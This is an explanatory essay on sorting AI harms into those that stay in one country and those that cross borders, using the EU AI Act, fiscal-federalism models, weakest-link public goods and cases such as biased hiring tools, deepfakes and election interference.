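# Separating AI harms that stay in one country from harms that cross borders, and how the EU AI Act divides them

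## What it means for an AI harm to stay in one country or cross borders

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in the country that uses it and people in countries that had nothing to do with it. Governments have begun to write laws against both kinds of harm, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most comprehensive so far. The two kinds differ in who could have prevented them, and therefore in which rules might work.

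When an employer's hiring software rejects qualified people because of their ethnicity, the harm falls on people who live in the employer's country or want to work there. Such bias is real, but it can favor either group, and rejected applicants have the same complaint either way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes to the white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, a wider gap than the 1.6 points economists had measured in a field experiment at 108 large American companies. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap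 or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of the Black-sounding names.

A harm would cross borders if someone used a model's help to grow and release a dangerous virus and the outbreak spread to other countries. This case is hypothetical, but developers take it seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outdid 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The practical effect of such help is less certain. Early studies that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no effect, but they were small and quickly became outdated as models improved. A later study found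 that AI helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks.

The biased hiring tool causes a *contained harm*, which falls almost wholly on people in the country where the AI system is deployed. The outbreak is a *spilling harm*, which reaches people in countries that neither built nor deployed the system and could not have stopped it. Few harms stay entirely within one country, so a contained harm can still affect some people abroad. One of the rejected applicants may have applied from another country, for example, but that alone does not make biased hiring an international problem.

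Both definitions draw on the economic concept of a *spillover*, or externality, which is a harm to someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Every spilling harm is a spillover, but many spillovers are contained. Biased hiring is a spillover because the employer chooses the software and the applicants are harmed by it. It is contained because everyone involved lives under one government, so the applicants can sue the employer there or vote for a stricter law. People who catch a disease released in another country can usually do neither.

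Whether a harm crosses borders is also separate from how severe it is. A benefits system that wrongly cuts off a hundred thousand families is a disaster contained within one country. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) described new AI risks as "ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety". Bigger harms in that range often spread further, but the definitions don't depend on size. Applying the definitions takes some foresight, because whoever writes a rule has to classify a harm before it happens. An outbreak that doctors stop in one town harms nobody abroad, but a rule against helping people start outbreaks still has to be based on where a disease could plausibly spread.

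### Models, systems, and who answers for them

An AI *model* is the trained component, and an AI *system* is the product built around it. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models inside it are models. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, cover AI systems in general but only one kind of model, the *general-purpose AI model*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that haven't reached the market. A tool that only sorts CVs is a system with a narrow purpose, even if it runs on a general-purpose model.

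The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for purely personal activity. In the hiring case, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the vendor built its tool on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the provider of the model and the vendor is the provider of the system. Most of a provider's duties begin when it first makes the product available in the EU, which the Act calls *placing on the market*.

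In the outbreak case, rules for deployers have almost no effect. A private person chatting with a model at home is not a deployer, and someone planning an attack would ignore the duties even if the law counted him as one. A rule about AI can therefore have much effect only on the provider.

### Four places that need not coincide

Any AI harm has four relevant locations: where developers built the model, where someone used it, where the damage occurred, and where someone could have prevented it.

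AI systems are routinely built in one country and used in another. Bengio and colleagues report that about 65% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. Most other countries therefore largely import advanced AI, so where a system was built cannot determine whether its harm stays in one country. If a foreign model were enough to make a harm international, a Portuguese employer who used American software to turn down Portuguese applicants would have caused an international harm. Nearly every AI harm outside the United States and China would then count as cross-border, making the distinction nearly useless.

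Even in hiring, a harm can involve more than one place. Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Plaintiffs allege that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40, among others, and the company calls the claims false. Workday argued that California's anti-discrimination law did not apply when it screened people based outside the state for jobs in other states and countries. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in June 2026 because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court was thus willing to apply the law of the vendor's home state to alleged harm elsewhere. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that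 the plaintiffs had proved none of their claims by mid-November 2026. It also describes how the court has distinguished what Workday's own AI does, for which applicants may sue Workday, from the criteria that an employer chose for itself. Preventing such harm can therefore require action by both the vendor and the employer, which may be in different places.

The two kinds of harm differ mainly in where they can be prevented. A government that objects to how hiring software treats its residents can ban it, require tests before anyone uses it, or let applicants sue the employer, wherever the vendor is based. If an attacker abroad uses an AI model to help cause an outbreak that spreads into a country, that country's government can close its borders and treat the sick. But the chances to stop the attack arose elsewhere, when the developer tested the model and chose its safeguards, and perhaps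 when a laboratory supplier could have checked the attacker's order for synthetic DNA.

International law already partly addresses this gap. In the context of environmental damage, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for "significant damage caused to persons located outside their territory" by activities that originate inside it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues that this principle also covers threats to life from AI development, though the court was not ruling on AI.

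### The EU AI Act in outline

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The Act allows *high-risk AI systems*, those whose use can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, but subjects them to product-style requirements such as testing and risk management. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software. Some other systems, such as those that make deepfakes, are subject only to transparency duties, and the rest, such as spam filters, have no specific obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for the most capable ones because of *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale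 risk specific to such models. That chapter has applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models and was "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI" (Lee and Chaudhry, *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*). It sorted systems by what people use them for. A general-purpose model has no single use, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) identifies this as the reason it fits badly into any of the Act's risk categories.

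The Council and the European Parliament, which amend and adopt EU laws, filled the gap. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved first. Its position of 6 December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that becomes part of a high-risk product, according to its press release (*Council of EU*, 2022). ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, so its popularity cannot have been the original reason for the change. In June 2023 the Parliament went further with layered rules that covered the underlying models, according to its history of the law, *Artificial intelligence act*.

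In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy objected that Parliament's rules for these models were too strict, and the Council favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the compromise was a stricter tier of rules for "high-impact" models only. Negotiators reached a deal in early December, after a session that lasted 36 hours by Gstrein and colleagues' account.

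By these accounts, the dispute was about how heavily to burden developers and how to handle a technology with no fixed purpose. Lawmakers do not seem to have divided the Act's two main sets of rules by how far a harm spreads. The two sets may still match domestic and cross-border harms, but any match would be partly luck and needs checking.

### Whether the rule fits the reach of the harm

Anyone who designs or judges an AI rule has to ask whether the companies it binds, the time at which it binds them and the people it protects fit the reach of the harm. A national law on how employers use hiring software binds everyone it needs to, but when an epidemic spreads from abroad, a law passed in the country where it arrives may bind nobody who could have prevented it.

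International action can also be a poor fit for a harm that stays in one country. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for experiment and can take long negotiations. A country that waited for a treaty before dealing with biased hiring would face these drawbacks for little gain. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefits of international action were lower or mixed for bias mitigation but strong for model evaluation.

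The Act's definitions help only a little in separating domestic harms from cross-border ones. Article 3 defines *risk* as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, regardless of where the harm falls. Only the definition of *widespread infringement* depends on the number of countries affected. In one variant, this is a breach of EU law that harms people in at least two member states other than the one where the act originated, or where the provider or deployer has its seat. This definition separates the place of damage from the place of origin, but it includes only member states, so damage in Kenya or Brazil does not count. Because the Act binds all 27 member states, a harm that crosses only the border between two of them still falls on people whose own governments helped write the rules.

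### Cases between the poles

Many AI harms fall somewhere between staying in one country and crossing borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a regional mayor in Australia considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. In the second, which is hypothetical, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical advice chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives out wrong health information. The table lists both alongside the two opening cases.

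| Case | Built in | Put to use in | Damage lands in | Best chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Any country, often a foreign one | The employer's country | The employer's country | The employer's country, with help from the vendor |
| Medical chatbot | The US (model) and a Southeast Asian country (chatbot) | The same Southeast Asian country | The same Southeast Asian country | The same country, by testing or withdrawing the chatbot |
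| False story about a mayor | The US | Any country with access to ChatGPT | Mainly Australia | Mainly the US, where the developer is |
| Outbreak | One country | The attacker's country | Every country the disease reaches | The developer's country and the attacker's |

Tran counts both middle cases as cross-border, because that definition covers any harm whose impacts, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. On the narrower definitions above, the medical chatbot's harm is contained, because its patients live in the country that deployed it and the authorities there can take it off the market. The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. Tran is concerned with who will compensate the victims, and a patient who tries to recover money from a foreign model developer faces unsettled law. Prevention depends on whether the victims' own government had some means of stopping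 the harm, as it did with the chatbot.

The mayor's case is harder to classify. The damage is small and mostly in one country, but Australia has far less control over a service run from the United States than over a chatbot that a local firm sells. Australia could threaten fines or block the service, though both are clumsy responses to one false story. The mayor's claim never went ahead, so no court decided whose law applied.

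Harms can also fall between the two categories because of their scale. Suppose vendors in thirty countries build screening tools on the same biased model. Each government can ban or correct the tools its own employers use, so each harm is contained in one country. But thirty regulators would each have to find the same flaw, when the model's developer could have corrected it once.

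## Deciding who should regulate a harm from where its damage lands

A government may have little reason to prevent a harm even when it can. Its own companies and taxpayers pay for a safeguard, and voters judge the government mostly on damage at home. If most of the damage would occur abroad, the only government that could require the safeguard may think it isn't worth the expense. Economists worked out the consequences for parks and rivers long before anyone had to regulate AI. Their argument has three steps, explained here with illustrative numbers.

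### A safeguard that costs 30 and prevents 100

Suppose a safeguard on an AI system costs 30 and prevents damage worth 100. A country that would suffer the whole 100 adopts it and gains 70. Suppose instead that the same damage spreads over many countries, and the one that could require the safeguard would suffer only 10 of it. That country would pay 30 to avoid 10 in damage, so it doesn't require the safeguard. The other countries lose 90, although the world would have gained 70 from the safeguard.

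The two governments differ only in the share of the damage that lands at home, and with these numbers the decision flips at 30%. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem among companies, which may invest too little in safety because many of the potential harms fall on other people. A national law can correct that because a government counts victims whom the company ignores, but no authority above governments can correct them in the same way.

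A country will sometimes regulate a harm that crosses borders out of self-interest. If the damage were 1,000 and the safeguard still cost 30, a country that bore a tenth of the damage would save 100 by adopting the safeguard. But it would spend at most 100 on prevention, even though preventing the damage would be worth 1,000 to the world as a whole. So the United States has good domestic reasons to stop American models from helping someone start an epidemic, but the global reasons are stronger.

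Inside a federal country, the central government can pay local governments to adopt safeguards that mostly benefit outsiders. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes the standard tool, a matching grant, which covers a larger share of the local cost when the spillover is larger. In the example, 90% of the benefit goes to outsiders, so a 90% grant would leave the country paying 3 for a benefit of 10, and it would adopt the safeguard. No world treasury pays such grants. The other countries could jointly offer a little over 20, far less than the 90 they would otherwise lose, but each would prefer that the others paid.

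Agrawal and colleagues also report two theoretical models in which regions correct the spillover on their own. In one, regions pay each other to prevent unwanted migration, and the payments happen to correct the spillover too. In the other, a region taxes polluting investment more heavily because pollution from next door harms it less than pollution produced at home, and this cancels the usual temptation to attract investment with low taxes. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that both are idiosyncratic exceptions. Neither carries over well to AI. People don't move between countries as freely as the first model requires, and driving an AI developer abroad gives little protection against an epidemic that would spread home from anywhere.

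### Two countries that want different rules

Spillovers alone give no reason to keep regulation below the highest available level of government. The economist Wallace Oates gave the classic reason in his 1972 decentralization theorem. The theorem covers public services that benefit only the people of one locality and that a central government could not supply more cheaply. For these services, letting each locality choose its own amount is at least as good as providing the same amount everywhere, and better when people in different localities want different amounts.

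Suppose two countries regulate hiring software on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and one wants 8 while the other wants 2. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets, so large mismatches matter much more than small ones. A common rule at 5 gives each country a loss of 3 × 3 = 9, for a total of 18. Every other common rule gives a higher total. At 6, for example, the losses are 4 and 16, for a total of 20. With separate rules at 8 and 2, neither country has any loss.

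The common rule is therefore better only if separate rules would leave uncontrolled spillovers worth more than 18 and the common rule would control them. Biased hiring has almost no spillovers, so separate rules are clearly better there. The loss of 18 reflects how much the two countries disagree. If they wanted 6 and 4, the loss from a common rule would be only 2, and a modest spillover would justify it. Governments probably disagree more about what counts as fair hiring than about whether an AI model should help a stranger grow a dangerous virus. If so, the virus case has both a large spillover and a small disagreement, although governments may still differ over how much AI progress they would give up to prevent that harm.

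Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why a central authority can't simply set a different standard for each country. A central agency knows less about what people want in each place, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others. Oates concluded that services should come from the lowest level of government whose territory covers both their benefits and their costs, and he meant this to apply to regulation as well as spending. He called this a rough guideline, since a matter that is local in one country may be national in another. A later model by Besley and Coate, which Agrawal and colleagues summarize, finds that for two communities with different tastes, local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong.

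The EU has a legal counterpart in the principle of *subsidiarity*. In areas where the EU and its member states share power, the EU may act only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone and the EU can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. Effects include spillovers across borders, and scale includes the savings from doing a job once instead of 27 times. But the principle only divides work between the EU and its members, so it doesn't cover whether the EU should pass a problem on to a worldwide body.

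Two points affect how far the 18 applies to AI. First, an international agreement can set a minimum instead of a uniform rule. With a minimum of 5, the strict country keeps its 8 and only the lenient one loses, so the total loss falls from 18 to 9. Second, a uniform rule can do damage by lowering the stricter country's standard. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem" (2007)* shows that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for centralizing. If separate governments would provide more than a central one, their neighbors benefit from the extra, and benefit more as spillovers grow. A weak worldwide rule on dangerous models that replaced a strict national one could leave everyone less safe, including people in countries that never had a strict rule.

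### When the least careful country sets the risk

So far we have assumed that one country's safeguard prevents a fixed amount of damage. Some kinds of safety depend instead on how everyone's efforts combine. Greenhouse gas emissions add up, so a tiny country that does nothing to cut its own has little effect on the outcome. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other patterns. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one country's vaccine serves everybody. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as with the links of a chain. Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is the protection everyone gets.

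Barrett (2007) applied the idea to countries and grouped the global public goods that depend on the states contributing least. Eradicating polio is the standard example, because the disease can spread again from any country that still has it.

Suppose three countries host developers of dangerous AI models, and a disaster that starts in any of them hits all three. In any year, the chance that a disaster starts is 1% in the first country, 1% in the second and 10% in the third. If these chances are independent, the probability of no disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 88.2%, so each country faces an 11.8% chance of being hit.

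| What changes | Chance in each country | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1%, 1%, 10% | 11.8% |
| One careful country halves its risk | 0.5%, 1%, 10% | 11.3% |
| Both careful countries remove their risk entirely | 0%, 0%, 10% | 10.0% |
| The careless country becomes as careful as the others | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.0% |

This is a softer version of Hirshleifer's rule, because the careful countries' efforts still help. The strict rule fits better when the danger comes from an attacker who can choose among models. Adding safeguards to the safest model then doesn't help as long as an equally capable, less guarded one is available. A country whose developers have no model capable enough to help an attacker cannot be the weakest link, so the countries that matter most may be few.

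Using the same numbers, suppose a disaster would cost each country 100. Raising the careless country's standards would then save each of them 8.8 a year on average, or about 26.5 in total. If the improvement costs 15 a year, the careless country will not pay for it alone to save 8.8. The other two would save 17.6 between them, so they could pay 7 of the cost and still gain 10.6. The careless country would then pay 8 and gain slightly as well. A careful country can get more safety by paying for another country's regulator than by spending the same money on its own.

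Hirshleifer showed that people come closer to the best level of protection in weakest-link problems than when contributions simply add up, and that they fall furthest short under the best-shot rule. When the smallest effort sets everyone's protection, nobody can slack and rely on the others, because slacking lowers their own protection too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction in laboratory games where players moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

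That is a reason to expect cooperation on dangerous AI to be easier than cooperation on climate. I would not rely on it too heavily, because the experimenter in a laboratory game fixes the payoffs, while governments disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. A government that estimates its own risk at 1% when it is really 10% sees no reason to change, and one that knows the true figure may have no inspectors. Bengio and colleagues note that a country may also trade safety measures for progress in its own AI industry, particularly if it believes other countries are not taking comparable measures.

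### Which AI policies gain most from international action

Dennis and colleagues applied a broader test to nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. Their test used four factors that give states an incentive to act internationally. *Cross-border externalities* are the spillovers discussed so far. *Regulatory arbitrage* means companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. *Uneven governance capacity* means some governments have far fewer experts and resources to govern AI than others. *Interoperability* is the ability of different countries' rules and standards to work together.

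| Policy area | What it concerns | Benefit of international action |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Cloud companies that rent out AI chips | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing where images, text and other media came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Recording and sharing failures | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Developers' procedures for finding and reducing risks | Strong |
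| Data privacy | Protection of personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Tracing where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who can get advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing discriminatory results | Lower or mixed |

For the areas in the lower half, Dennis and colleagues recommend national governance or a lighter degree of international action.

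Bias mitigation's low ranking fits the arithmetic, since biased hiring is a contained harm. But chips and personal data cross borders constantly, and both areas are in the lower group too. A plausible explanation is that governments want very different things in these areas. Privacy standards vary with national attitudes, and countries that make chips have different interests from countries that want to buy them. In the terms of the two-country example, countries would have to give up a lot to agree on a single rule.

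Each of the nine areas is a tool that can serve more than one purpose. For example, a team evaluating a model can check it for both racial bias and knowledge of virology. The strong result for evaluations therefore supports some cooperation on harms that stay in one country, even though bias mitigation itself had a weaker result.

Bengio and colleagues list the same four factors as problems that countries find harder to solve without strong international coordination. They also list drawbacks of coordination, including lost sovereignty, fewer experiments, slow negotiations and less flexibility for countries to adapt rules to their own culture, economy and institutions. The 18 in the example roughly measures lost flexibility but leaves out the cost of negotiating. If negotiating costs 5, spillovers have to exceed 23 before a common rule is worthwhile. Delay is another drawback, because the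 best AI systems improve from month to month while major legislation usually takes years. Their report makes no recommendation on where coordination is needed and calls the question an ongoing challenge.

### Reasons to cooperate on harms that stay at home

Only one of the four factors is about damage crossing a border. The other three can justify cooperation between countries even on harms that stay in one country, which is an objection to deciding who should regulate a harm only by where its damage lands.

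In the earlier example of thirty countries whose vendors build hiring tools on one biased model, suppose it costs a regulator 4 to find the flaw. In twenty large countries the bias does damage worth 10 each, so their regulators all pay for the test, spending 80 in total. In ten small countries the damage is worth only 3 each, so their regulators don't test, and their residents bear damage of 30. Acting separately therefore costs 110, even though no damage crosses a border. A single shared test would cost 4 and could protect all thirty countries if its results reached every regulator. Oates's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the center has no cost advantage, and here it has a very large one.

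Incompatible rules also cause waste. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of technical standards for AI governance, points out that a system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so companies repeat assessments and hesitate to sell abroad. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. A small country with unusual rules may therefore lose access to useful products. *Position* proposes a shared, machine-readable way of describing AI risks that would work alongside national laws, but acknowledges that standards can favor large companies and shut out firms from poorer countries unless the standards are open and cheap to implement.

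Different rules can still produce similar results. Bennett School (2026), a report from the University of Cambridge's school of public policy, calls this "functional equivalence". Its example is bias, which the EU tackles through legal compliance and the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN tackle through voluntary standards and notices to users. The idea is sensible, but it's too early to test it on the AI Act's rules for hiring software, which don't apply until December 2027.

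Regulatory arbitrage may be the most serious reason to coordinate on contained harms, since governments could weaken their rules to attract AI companies. Lancieri argues in *AI regulation* that researchers have neglected strategic behavior by countries and companies in the international competition over AI rules. Evidence from other fields is less alarming than the phrase "race to the bottom" implies. Oates reviewed studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states. None of the studies found that states cut spending on pollution control or that the environment got worse, and some evidence suggested a race to the top. In a simulation Oates cited of regions competing over taxes on investment, the losses were typically around 3% of the revenue raised.

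American states in the 1980s are a distant comparison for countries competing over AI. But hiring software gives another reason to worry less about companies relocating to avoid regulation, since a country can regulate the employer wherever the vendor is based. Relocation is more of a threat when the rules apply to developers. A company could train a dangerous model in a lenient country and offer it worldwide, but then the harm crosses borders.

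Regulators can also cooperate on contained harms by sharing test results, risk descriptions and warnings, without agreeing on how strict to be. The countries in the two-country example could use the same test for bias and still set their rules at 8 and 2, so they would avoid the loss of 18.

### A central body or a network of national regulators

Harms that cross borders call for some kind of international action, but that could range from national regulators exchanging test results to a world agency with the power to halt AI training.

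One argument for stronger institutions is that the problem is international. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global initiatives to cross-border externalities and to AI's development across borders. The most ambitious proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers national regulation of the most advanced models alongside bodies and treaties modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One aim is to assure governments that nobody is secretly training unsafe models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would include the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. In Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Yoshua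 Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, compares the situation to nuclear risk and says an international agreement on AI governance is in every country's rational interest.

One objection is that AI covers too many technologies, with different risks, for any single regime. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) treats this as important but not entirely convincing. Energy and the environment are also hard to define, yet national governments have ministries for them. A central body could also limit itself to harms that cross borders, which would keep it out of disputes over privacy and bias.

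The more practical objection is that such a body doesn't exist and major powers may not want one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that no central institution has the authority or capacity to coordinate AI rules. It predicts that AI governance will resemble that of finance, climate, food safety and forestry, where no single authority is in control. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend strengthening the existing "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions, because competition between states over AI, international bodies that work badly, and disagreement about priorities stand in the way of anything more ambitious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI also presumed in its 2023 report that there would be several institutions. The arrangement may have no designer, since *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026)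 notes that legal scholar Matthijs Maas's 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance never mentions an architect.

In the weakest-link example, a network of careful regulators who only improve their own countries' safety can lower the risk from 11.8% to 10.0% at best. The network can lower it much more by bringing in the careless country and giving that country's regulator the tests, training and money it lacks. A network can do this faster than a treaty could, provided that the country wants help.

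If a government profits from its carelessness and hides it, shared tests and good advice won't be enough. Other countries would then need inspections and some way to make the government change course, which proposals for a nuclear-style agency offer. But a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, so such an agency would have the same difficulty as a network in getting the careless country to take part. Its advantage is that once a country joins, it can check whether that country keeps its promises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that countries don't need identical rules but do need to close the gaps that open when companies develop, deploy and use AI across borders, and that coordination works only if the relevant actors take part.

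*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that diplomacy is prudent but argues that the United States should concentrate on governance at home, because the political climate is poor for ambitious global agreements. It expects brief chances for cooperation later, which a country with working rules would be better placed to take, and expects private governance organizations to operate across borders more easily than governments do. How much this approach achieves depends on whether the United States is the weakest link. If it is, better American rules could cut the risk from 11.8% to 3.0% without any treaty. If the United States is already one of the careful countries, even perfect American rules would leave the risk at 10.9%.

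## Sorting particular AI harms step by step

Whether a harm calls for national or international rules depends on a few facts about it, and a government can usually work these out before anyone gets hurt. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Where are the victims?
2. Could the deploying country have prevented the harm by its own rules?
3. Does the harm spread after it first occurs?
4. Can anyone reverse the harm or compensate the victims?
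5. How many countries must fail before everyone is at risk?

Whether a harm is contained or spilling depends on the answers about victims and prevention. In the second question, "could" means that a government has the legal power and practical means to prevent the harm, even if it is unwilling to. If a ruling party uses AI to spread lies about the opposition, the harm is contained because the government could prevent it, even though it is responsible for the harm.

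The other answers help in choosing a rule. If money can repair the damage, a country can let victims sue afterwards, but if nobody can undo it, the rule has to prevent it. The fewer governments that have to fail for a harm to reach people everywhere, the closer it is to a weakest-link problem. Biased hiring software reaches applicants everywhere only if every government lets it through, while a pandemic can spread everywhere after one government fails.

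### Three routes across a border

In *contagion*, damage in one country causes damage in others. China reported the first cluster of Covid-19 cases on the last day of 2019, and by 11 March 2020 the disease had reached 114 countries. Software can spread the same way. In 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it copied itself through company networks, crippling firms including the Danish shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Neither case involved AI, but a biological or computer virus made with an AI model's help could cross borders in the same way.

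In *remote action*, someone in one country attacks or defrauds people in another. The damage stays with the intended targets unless the weapon spreads, as NotPetya did.

In *repetition*, companies sell the same flawed product in many countries, and the harm in each country stays there. One way to tell repetition from contagion is to ask whether a fix in one country would help the others. If Portugal corrects its employers' hiring tools, Brazilian applicants are no better off unless the vendor changes the product for everybody. In contagion, every other country benefits when one country stops an outbreak at its source.

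### Hiring, credit and medical devices

A government can act alone against credit discrimination. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Because the lender and the borrowers were subject to American law, the state needed no help from abroad.

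Harm from hiring software is more likely to repeat across borders, because a few vendors serve very many employers. More than 80% of American employers use AI tools of the kind Workday sells, according to surveys mentioned in Claims Journal. The June 2026 ruling against Workday gives California, the vendor's home state, a way to act on all these cases at once, so the harm can be stopped there as well as in the employer's own country. The judge held that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She had called Workday's argument against applying California law "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang,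 Judge Says*.

Medical devices can do far worse harm that stays within one country. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, looked at TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas.

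The reports show only that something went wrong while a surgeon was using the device, not that AI caused it. The number of reports would also rise if more hospitals bought the device. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link. The dispute doesn't affect how the harm is sorted, because the patients were in American operating rooms and an American regulator had authorized the device. A harm can be contained even if, like a stroke, it is irreversible.

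*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices with FDA authorization and found 43 recalls. It also searched safety notices on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries and found 686 relevant notices, but only 179 after removing duplicates, which suggests that manufacturers often publish the same warning in several countries. Of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices, 7 had a recall, compared with 22 of the 826 devices that appeared in neither the European nor the American reports. These numbers are small, but they support sharing warnings between regulators, even for harms that each country can handle itself.

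### Chatbots and children

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an American company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, in a Florida federal court. She alleged that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The family, the company and the court were all in the United States, so the harm stayed within one country, though compensation cannot reverse it.

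The harm would still have been mostly contained if the family had lived elsewhere. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about a month later with an age check and other changes. A country can protect its children from a foreign chatbot this way if the company wants to keep doing business there. Such an order is less effective against a small service without an office or paying customers in the country, or against a model that a teenager can download and run at home.

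### Sexual deepfakes, elections and cyberattacks

When someone uses AI to make intimate images of another person without consent, the classification of the harm depends on where the perpetrator is. Bengio and colleagues found ample documentation of this practice, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. If a schoolboy makes such images of a classmate, the police can deal with him under national law, so the harm is contained. If an extortionist abroad makes them, the harm counts as remote action. In either case, copies may spread around the world, but they further harm the same victim rather than creating new ones.

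A government can also act against the tool. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Blocking doesn't work on image generators that people have already downloaded, so for those the law can only punish the user.

Election manipulation also has a domestic and a foreign form. In January 2024 an American political consultant used an AI clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission, an American regulator, fined him $6 million. That August OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that it linked to an Iranian operation writing about the American presidential election. Most of the operation's social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments.

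In the Iranian case, the target country was also home to the company whose model the operation used. If the same people had targeted Moldova, its government could have ordered social media companies to remove posts and warned voters, but it could not have closed accounts at an American company or arrested anyone in Tehran. This is a spilling harm by remote action, although it comes closer to a contained one the more damage the target country can prevent through its own rules on platforms and campaigning. It differs from a pandemic because a lapse in one country exposes one chosen target at a time instead of everybody.

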